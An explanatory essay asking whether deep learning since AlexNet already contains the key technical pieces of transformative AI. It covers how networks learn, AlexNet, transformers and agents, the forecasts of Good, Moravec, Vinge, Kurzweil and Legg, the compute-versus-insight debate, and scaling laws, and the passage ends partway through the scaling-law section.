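# Does deep learning since AlexNet already contain the key technical pieces of transformative AI?

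## The claim and the systems it rests on

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers show a large network of simple computing units many examples of a task instead of writing out rules for it, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network makes few errors. The main ideas date from the 1980s and earlier, but the method became dominant only after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of the best-known AI systems since then also use deep learning, including the chatbots and software-writing agents of 2026.

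Decades ago, a few futurists predicted that machine intelligence would arrive once computers were powerful enough to run large learning networks. Some people now make the endgame claim, which is that AI since 2012 is the last stage those futurists foresaw, with scale and engineering still to come but no basic discovery left to make. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern came close to this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a very large network trained on internet text. Gwern wrote that the deep learning revolution "has begun as foretold" and that the roboticist Hans Moravec's old estimates of when computers would be powerful enough were holding up. Gwern argued that simple networks kept getting more capable as they grew, but did not consider GPT-3 a finished design and called its architecture obsolete.

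The endgame claim combines a historical statement (futurists foresaw this) with a technical one (nothing basic is missing). A forecaster can correctly predict when computers will become powerful enough but be wrong that computing power was all that was missing. Even people who expect machines far beyond human ability leave the technical statement open. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that minor adjustments to current techniques might be enough, but that important obstacles might equally remain.

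### Transformative AI and AGI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as, roughly, AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasters often turn this definition into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The review, written for the research organisation RAND, covers expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Language models drafted most of its text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

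Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can, though definitions vary widely. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at most economically valuable work. Another definition in the RAND review compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

With so much latitude, people looking at the same machines disagree about whether AGI exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model of September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived years earlier, with the first language models, because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, thinks current systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent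 machine would not have to read the entire internet. A comment in *Nature* in early 2026, which Tree of Woe quotes at length in *Well, That Happened Fast*, used almost the definition given above and concluded that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved".

Transformative AI is a steadier target because a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would be hard to miss. No such change had happened by late 2026. But it would depend on much besides the technology, so Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when its social effects start to be measurable. They note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and argues that nobody can know on the day a system is released whether it will transform anything. Slow economic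 change is therefore weak evidence that a technical piece is missing. The endgame claim concerns whether known methods can produce systems capable of transforming society once people use them.

### Three readings

People who agree that deep learning matters disagree about how much it lacks. They read the claim in roughly three ways, and evidence could count against each.

| Reading | What transformative AI still needs | An observation that would count against it |
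|---|---|---|
| Strong | More compute (computing power), data and engineering, applied to existing methods | Much larger training runs keep raising scores on familiar tests, while performance on new kinds of problem stalls |
| Middle | One or more advances within deep learning as large as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models | An ability that supposedly awaits a new idea, such as lasting learning on the job, appears in a system built only from existing methods |
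| Weak | A further shift as large as deep learning itself | A single transformer-sized change inside deep learning removes the failures that critics blame on deep learning as such |

The strong reading is the technical half of the endgame claim. It allows for steady improvement in methods, so a better training recipe would not refute it. The line between it and the middle reading is blurry because people can disagree about whether an advance was a large idea or good engineering.

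The two are easily confused. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that researchers would find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the earlier networks for text. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling has failed. The quoted words don't go that far, because a person can expect a better architecture and still think the present one would eventually lead to transformative AI, at greater cost. Only someone who thinks the new architecture is *necessary* holds the middle reading.

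### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It is made of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In most of AlexNet, that function was max(0, x), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A "deep" network has many layers. The parameters consist of the weights and some added constants, and they hold whatever the network has learned.

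Training usually begins with random weights. The smallest possible case shows what happens next. Take one unit with a single weight of 0.5 and no further function. The input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The unit gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight, here −8, which means that raising the weight will lower the error. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope:

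new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.58. The output becomes 1.16 and the error falls to about 3.4. Training a real network repeats this for every weight at once, over many examples.

Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network. It first calculates how the error depends on the last layer's outputs, then uses the chain rule of calculus to work back one layer at a time to the first. At each layer, it reuses the results from the layer after it, so finding all the slopes takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Changing each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take millions of runs for one step.

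This approach to AI, connectionism, had a rival in symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and a program reasons over them. A symbolic medical program might contain the rule that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis. A doctor can read and correct that rule, but somebody has to write it first. A connectionist network instead learns whatever regularities reduce its error. It may have no single weight that stands for "fever", and people struggle to work out which regularities it has learned.

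### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes AlexNet. It is a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue and epilogue. AlexNet won a contest that used photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people had labelled by hand. A program had to name the object in each picture, choosing from 1,000 categories. The usual measure is top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses.

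The network had eight layers with weights. The first five were convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the image, and the same weights are used at every position, so a detector for a feature works wherever the feature appears. The first layer had 96 such detectors, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. After training, many of them responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour, though nobody had specified this. The last three layers were fully connected, meaning that each unit took input from every unit in the layer before, and the final layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. The network had 650,000 units and about 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the set roughly 90 times, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards with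 3 gigabytes of memory each.

The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger set of 15 million ImageNet pictures. The single network described above had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five similar networks trained only on the contest's images reduced this to 16.4%. Averaging and extra data thus account for about three points of the lead, and the single network would still have won by eight points.

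The runner-up was also a learned system, not a symbolic one. It averaged several classifiers trained on image features that people had designed. AlexNet showed that a network could learn better features than experts could design. It did not test whether networks can replace explicit rules in reasoning, and most doubts about the weak reading concern that question.

Much of AlexNet's design was old. Several researchers had worked out backpropagation by the mid-1980s. Kunihiko Fukushima described an ancestor of the convolutional network in 1980, and by 1990 Yann LeCun and others were training such networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks disappointed in the 1980s because "they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

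The scale was new, and so was what made it possible. Fei-Fei Li's team had released ImageNet only in 2009, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that it received little attention at first. Fast code for graphics cards made a network of this size practical. Two of the training techniques were also recent:

- The function max(0, x) had entered use in 2010. In a test on a smaller network it reached the same training error six times faster than the traditional smooth function.
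- Dropout, from 2012, switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half every time an example comes in, so that units cannot lean on particular partners. Without it the network overfitted badly, meaning that it fitted its training pictures at the expense of new ones.

The team also used random crops and mirror images, an established technique, to make the training set 2,048 times larger. The copies closely resembled one another, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

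The 2012 paper already contained a limited version of the strong reading, the expectation that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available" (GPUs are graphics cards). By 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three, which the paper's 2017 epilogue attributes not only to better hardware but also to more layers and "a host of technical advances".

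### From image recognition to agents

The main systems since AlexNet have kept gradient descent and backpropagation, but changed the network's architecture, the data, or what training rewards. This route was not obvious at the time. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general AI to come from agents that learned from scratch in games such as StarCraft and Go. Those agents became superhuman at their games but did not generalise beyond them.

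Google researchers introduced the transformer in the same year. It uses a mechanism called attention, which lets the model relate each word in a passage directly to any other word available to it and learn which ones matter. During training it processes all the words in parallel, which suits graphics cards and made training on huge collections of text much more efficient.

Pretraining on text teaches such a network to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Around 2020, researchers found that error falls predictably as model size, data and compute increase, which gave companies a reason to pay for larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, and could take on tasks such as translation or unscrambling anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input.

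A model that continues text well needs more training to become a useful assistant. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers the second network scores highly. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

Researchers then extended reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, from games to reasoning. A model writes out long chains of reasoning about problems in mathematics or programming, and training makes the chains that end in a correct answer more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. Its successor, o3, learned through the same kind of training to search the web and use other tools while reasoning.

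An AI agent of 2025 or 2026 is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. These steps repeat until the job is finished. Clark sees this as a return to the ambition of 2017, this time on top of a pretrained model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other results, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

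### Two questions inside the dispute

Experts who accept this history still draw opposite conclusions from it. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to two closely related questions: whether scaling will keep improving capabilities at the largest sizes, and whether those capabilities are sufficient for general intelligence.

Different evidence bears on continuation and sufficiency. The main support for continuation is that the link between compute and error has held over several orders of magnitude. The main worry is a shortage of data. One estimate in the RAND review is that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how far machine-written text can replace it. None of this settles sufficiency, because a model's error at predicting text could fall on schedule for another decade while some important ability failed to appear.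 On sufficiency, Sarma and colleagues set the breadth of current systems, from programming to medicine, against failures on unfamiliar problems and multi-step reasoning. The study they cite for those failures dates from October 2024, before most reasoning models were released, so it is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Sarma and colleagues name two camps, "continuation and sufficiency" and "plateau and insufficiency". These labels leave out people who expect scaling to keep working but not to be enough, though the review's table of positions includes them. This group thinks targeted changes in architecture are also necessary, which is close to the middle reading, and expects AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who hold the strong reading expect it between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, while those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in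 the 2050s or later. The review also describes a more severe form of insufficiency, in which current systems cannot invent the architectures that would replace them, so people would have to make the missing discovery without their help.

People inside the leading laboratories treat both questions as open. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write that the likely form of human-level AI is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". They take equally seriously the possibility that the current paradigm will reach its limits by the end of the decade.

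Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. Both camps predict that scores on existing tests will keep rising, so higher scores would not show which camp is right. It would be more informative to see whether such models can handle problems unlike anything in their training data, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. This would first require tests that can distinguish real generalisation from skilful interpolation between known examples, and Sarma and colleagues consider building them an unsolved problem in its own right.

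## What earlier futurists expected

The historical half of the endgame claim is that futurists foresaw the present stage of AI. The futurists people usually cite reasoned similarly. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, projected when computers would be cheap enough to match it, and expected human-level intelligence around then or somewhat later. They said less about the software and disagreed about it.

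### Five forecasters

The earliest of these forecasts came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network.

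Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimates Gwern thought were holding up, changed his forecast several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he proposed an Apollo-scale effort that might have supplied enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, he was hoping for a supercomputer in twenty years. His 1988 book *Mind Children* put humanlike machines about forty years away. In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, he expected a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being by 2040.

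Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technological progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the range largely on the trend in hardware, but he expected many false starts in the software, which would therefore arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He also thought that close links between people and computers might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

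The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the same curves. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) put human-level AI at about 2029. He argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the singularity would come in about 2045, the date that an archived encyclopaedia entry, *Technological singularity*, also attributes to him. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, was forecasting human-level AI for the mid-2020s at around that time, according to Gwern's account of his early writings.

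| Forecaster | Date | Hardware threshold | Expected route to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More likely than not by 2000 | Millions of units working in parallel | A very large neural network, taught by reward and punishment much as a child is |
| Moravec, 1988 | About 2028 | 10 trillion operations a second | Further development of the robots and symbolic programs of the time |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Substantially more than a human brain | Trial and error in AI, or else computer networks, human–computer links or biology |
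| Moravec, 1998–99 | About 2040, with the hardware ready before 2030 | 100 trillion instructions a second | Four generations of robots, the last with reasoning programs added |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human level about 2029, singularity about 2045 | 20,000 trillion calculations a second (1999) | Scanning the brain and copying its methods |
| Legg, around 2010 | Mid-2020s | Brain-scale computing, from the same hardware trend | Neural networks and learning from reward, with parts modelled on the brain |

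By late 2026, only Good's predicted date had clearly proved wrong. Legg's has just arrived, and whether he was right depends on the definition of AGI.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec built robot vision systems, so he knew roughly how many instructions a computer needs to find an edge in a picture. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it to convert nerve tissue into computing power. The retina checks about a million small patches of the image for edges and motion, ten times a second, and an efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each check:

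1,000,000 patches × 10 checks a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He then scaled this up to the whole brain, and his two totals differ only because he changed the scaling factor. In 1988 he multiplied by about 10,000 and got 10 trillion operations a second. By 1998 he had decided that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 trillion. A year later he compared weights instead. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing layer 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000, and he rounded the result to 100 trillion again.

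The scaling from the retina to the whole brain is imprecise. Moravec recalled that the 1988 factor came from counting neurons, but the counts in his 1998 paper (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain) differ by a factor of only 1,000, which would give a total of 1 trillion. The same measurement of the retina can therefore support totals from 1 trillion to 100 trillion.

Moravec's estimate also assumes that efficient programs can reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron. His 100 trillion instructions a second allow only 1,000 per neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. Kurzweil instead counted connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's later figure. Vinge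 describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the computers of the day could have fallen short of the brain by a factor of 10 billion.

Moravec offered one check on the whole-brain estimate that did not rely on vision. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have had to run about 3 trillion instructions a second to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of the whole-brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that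 fraction, so the agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

Errors of this size have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Computing power for a given price doubled every 12 to 18 months in the 1980s and 1990s, and at that rate a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only three to five years. An error by a factor of 10 billion would move it by decades, and Vinge accepted that in that case the singularity might never come.

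### Which date Moravec gave

Later writers attribute three different dates for human-level AI to *Mind Children*: 2010, 2028, and a range from 2010 to 2030. Much of the confusion comes from one sentence, in which Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

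*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined dialogue, uses the supercomputer date and has a fictional Moravec predict strong AI for about 2010. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this an uncharitable misreading and took Moravec's book to mean some time between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo quoted a claim that page 68 of the book puts human-level machines in 2028, under the words "Human equivalence in 40 years". He then skimmed the book and found that the forty years applied to the computing power of a personal computer, and that the book expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

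Moravec's later statements favour 2028. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, the preface to his book *Robot*, says that *Mind Children* had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years. "Performance" here means what the machine can do, and forty years from 1988 is 2028. His date cannot have been 2010 because, according to his 2004 account, by the mid-1980s he no longer thought AI researchers were likely to get a supercomputer. The computer's price is less certain than the year, since *Mind Children* says $1,000 and both of his recollections say $10,000. The year is also approximate, since forty is a round number and in 2004 he gave the hardware date as "about 2020 or 2030".

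Moravec later pushed his date back. In the 1998 preface he again put humanlike competence forty years away, which makes it 2038, close to the 2040 of *Rise of the Robots*. But in the same year he expected home computers to reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030, so he was now allowing about a decade between affordable hardware and humanlike competence. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised an argument that, ten years on, was starting to look wrong. Gwern read the 1998 paper more favourably, taking Moravec to mean that research could begin in earnest only once there was enough computing power.

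### When the hardware arrived

The supercomputer half of the 1988 forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. (Yudkowsky's essay gives the year as 2008.) No humanlike machine followed, so reaching that speed was not enough to produce one. This is weak evidence about whether a serious attempt would have worked, because, as Moravec noted, roboticists could not use machines of that class.

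*Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) uses Nvidia's RTX 4090 as the comparison for the personal computer. This consumer graphics card came out in 2022, and newer cards have since overtaken it. It performs about 80 trillion floating-point operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is eight times the 1988 threshold and four fifths of the 1998 one. It costs $2,000 to $4,000, and the lower price is arguably within Moravec's $1,000 after adjusting for inflation since 1988.

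The units differ, though. Moravec counted instructions, which are basic steps such as adding two 10-digit numbers or storing a result. A floating-point operation on 16-bit numbers is a single addition or multiplication, accurate to about three digits. The card also reaches its top speed only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once, while an ordinary processor can do something different at every step. The comparison is reasonable for neural networks, which consist mostly of this repetitive arithmetic, but it would overstate the card's speed on the hand-written programs of Moravec's day.

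The forecast falls short on memory. *Mind Children* put the requirement at 100 terabits, or 12.5 terabytes, and the 1998 paper put it at 100 terabytes, assuming that each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores about one byte. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of onboard memory, about a five-hundredth of the smaller figure. A cheap disk could hold 12.5 terabytes, but a neural network cannot run at full speed from a disk. Moravec had observed that computers tend to have about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS. He knew that specialised video processors were an exception, and the graphics cards that now run neural networks descend from them.

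Both of his thresholds also cover only the computation needed to run a mind, which must first be trained. A brain that performs 100 trillion operations a second for thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds, performs 10²³ in total. A single RTX 4090 would take about forty years to do as many. Training a system sooner requires many machines, so the price of one personal computer does not determine when AI arrives.

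Early forecasters guessed far too low about how much anyone would pay for AI hardware. Grace (2015), who studied hardware prices for the research group AI Impacts, listed this amount as one of the things a forecaster needs to know, along with the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling and how much hardware is needed to match the brain. Good doubted that anyone would raise more than about £100 million before the first machine existed. Moravec asked in 1998 why anybody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". By then he called his own 1978 proposal to spend billions of dollars on hardware implausible, but it is closer to what AI companies now do.

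The same 1998 paper contains the answer to his question. A trained program can be copied, whereas each person has to learn individually. Moravec expected factories to train robot software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, then copy the results into every robot they sold. A very expensive computer can pay for itself if the cost of training is spread over all the copies. AI companies train large language models this way. Moravec applied the idea to robots and did not see that it undermined his argument about supercomputers.

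### Insight or computing power

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, held in the 1970s that existing machines were already fast enough for human-level AI. He thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. He did not dispute Moravec's extrapolations of computer power. His referee's report for Harvard University Press, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), recommended publication and called them "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

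Moravec replied that computers had become about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs had hardly benefited. Budgets tightened, research groups multiplied, and researchers moved from their institutions' mainframes to their own workstations, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. By 1998 a typical program had 500 MIPS, and machines were reading print, recognising speech and steering cars across the country. Chess offers a rough comparison, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best hardware throughout those decades, and chess programs kept improving. This supports Moravec's explanation, although chess has fixed rules and a clear winner and might have been easier in any case.

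Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing did much to shape the debate about AI risk, held a view closer to McCarthy's. He thought the main obstacle was understanding how to design a mind, and that a small team with the right insight could overcome it without vast computing resources. This scenario was known as "a brain in a box in a basement". Steven Byrnes still defends a version of the idea, in which a fairly simple algorithm has yet to be discovered.

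In 2021 Yudkowsky still thought that the computing power needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building minds. He argued that the date of AGI therefore depends on that knowledge, on how much computing power each level of knowledge requires, and on how much computing power is available. Forecasters can plot only the last of these. He was also confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in quick succession. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. He added that evolution had little time to make general intelligence efficient.

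Even if all of this is right, it doesn't help a small team much, because the team could prove that a cheaper design is possible and still be far from finding one. In 2025 the essayist John David Pressman wrote that AGI had turned out to be "mostly compute constrained rather than IQ/design constrained", and that this dismayed people who had planned to out-think richer competitors.

AlexNet only partly supports Pressman's account. Computing power had been scarcer than ideas, but three people built the network with two consumer graphics cards, which is close to the basement project in the story. Later systems fit his account better, since GPT-3 and its successors needed budgets that no small team has.

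The discussion under Yudkowsky's essay shows why "mostly" is hard to define. Carl Shulman, who researches AI forecasting, argued that computing power deserves the most emphasis because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour on AI has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, responded by asking whether any amount of computing power could make chatbots like ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

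According to Christiano, a team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and a team with modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore contributed far more to reaching the 1995 standard of play, but algorithms contributed more to reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could scarcely play that well on any machine. To explain both results, Mark Xu, another commenter, proposed that a new algorithm may be little better than the old one on a small computer, and that its main advantage is that it keeps improving on a large one.

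So Pressman is right about the basement, at least for the systems built so far. His wider verdict goes beyond the evidence, because growing computing power helped only people whose methods could make use of it. The verdict also assumes that the remaining obstacles will be of the same kind. That assumption is the technical half of the endgame claim, and it is still disputed.

### Learning, and what the machines learned from

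Good was the most accurate of these futurists about learning versus hand design. He expected a suitable neural network to learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, without its builders having to solve the theory of meaning. He was vaguer about the mechanism. He proposed that each connection have a small chance of growing stronger when it helped make a unit fire, and a small chance of weakening when it went unused. Unlike backpropagation, this scheme doesn't calculate how much each connection contributed to a mistake.

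Moravec accepted machine learning gradually. The 2025 review describes the near absence of neural networks from *Mind Children* as surprising, because they were fashionable in the 1980s and because the brain's computing power is an odd benchmark for anyone who doesn't expect a brain-like machine. Ten years later he had seen learning take over. At the end of the 1980s, programs that read print relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but the best ones of the late 1990s learned everything from examples. He explained that larger programs have more settings than programmers can adjust by hand. AlexNet later demonstrated the same point with photographs. Yet he still expected to add reasoning programs for the final step to human intelligence. He described these as far more sophisticated descendants of theorem provers and expert systems, the rule-based programs of symbolic AI.

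The expected route was much further from what happened. *Rise of the Robots* lays out four generations of machines, matched to the brains of animals:

- By about 2010, robots with the mind of a lizard (5,000 MIPS) would do simple chores.
- Mouselike robots (100,000 MIPS) would learn from reward and punishment.
- Monkeylike robots (5 million MIPS) would rehearse their actions in an internal simulation of the world.
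- Humanlike robots (100 million MIPS) would reason in the abstract.

Moravec expected each generation to take about a decade, with physical skill coming first and abstract thought last, as in evolution. The systems of the 2020s developed in nearly the opposite order. They could write essays and computer programs while general-purpose household robots were still rare. Moravec warned in the preface to *Robot* that his schedule was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

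Kurzweil's route, through detailed scans of the brain, did not produce today's leading systems. In a 2023 comment, Gwern rated Legg the best at foreseeing deep learning and said everyone else was wrong about its prospects and timing. About half of Legg's reasoning rested on the hardware trend, which held up. The other half came from excitement about the neuroscience of the mid-2000s, which was supposed to supply the parts of a mind for DeepMind to join together. According to Gwern, the field has since forgotten or abandoned most of that work, and the transformer owes even less to the brain than most designs do. Gwern also rated Moravec "pretty good", but faulted him for playing down training, overestimating robotics and expecting results too soon.

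None of the five proposed training a network to predict ordinary text, the basis of today's language models. Good came closest, because he thought the first machine would need great facility with language and that natural language, more than formal logic, might be essential to scientific imagination. But he wanted the machine to have language mainly so that a human instructor could teach it quickly, and his plan did not have it learn from the large body of existing text. He made learning from reward central, but in practice it came later, as further training for models that had already learned to predict text.

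Moravec did well when he extended a long-running trend and badly when he described particular machines, so the 2025 review suggests that long-range forecasters should perhaps rely more on trends than on detailed knowledge of methods. The reviewer is wary of this lesson because some trends stop. Computer interfaces changed completely about once a decade up to the 1980s, and Moravec reasonably expected this to continue, but people still type into files and click on menus.

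In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described what would disprove his central assumption that greater computing power leads to human-level abilities. Researchers would find particular human or animal skills that machines still lacked after their hardware had matched the whole brain, and would then have to identify what computers were missing. In 1999 he saw no evidence of such a missing principle, but computers were then about a million times too weak for anyone to look for one. By his figures for processing speed, computers are now powerful enough for that search.

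## The view that existing methods are enough

People who hold the strong reading do not expect anyone to find a missing principle. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, set out this view in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever new methods matter very little and a few basic factors matter a great deal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked him in February 2026 what the scaling hypothesis now amounted to. Amodei replied that his had not changed, and recalled seven factors:

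- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working as training grows, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- normalisation and conditioning (he counted these as the sixth and seventh), which keep the numbers inside a network stable during training

The list leaves out architecture and any special method for reasoning, memory or planning, and the hypothesis is mostly the claim that progress does not depend on these. The reasoning models of the 2020s came from adding reward training to text prediction, as the list would suggest, although some researchers in 2017 had treated reasoning as a separate problem from language. But the list is so loose that almost any improvement can count as better data, a better objective or more stable training, and somebody still has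 to think of the improvement. The hypothesis would clearly fail only if progress came to depend on a part that people had to design for one mental ability.

Amodei used "the end of the exponential" to mean that models were close to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", not that progress was slowing. He described models rising from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student and then to professional work, with programming further ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei put the chance of reaching the "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%. Amodei's main doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check.

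Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted (Fortune, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test that Brockman described as saturated, told the Australian Computer Society (ACS) that Astra was meaningful progress but that the foundation was not calling the model AGI.

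Brockman is more committed to the prediction that text models will reach AGI than to their present design. In April he told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), that the debate about how far text models can go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that whether the system is a transformer or something else is a detail. He also said that progress looks exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts up close. Someone who holds the middle reading could agree with that.

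### Scaling laws

Much of this confidence comes from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute. The best-known one dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the results:

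L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, or average prediction error. At each step, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
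- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers chose to fit the data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each kind of extra error shrinks.

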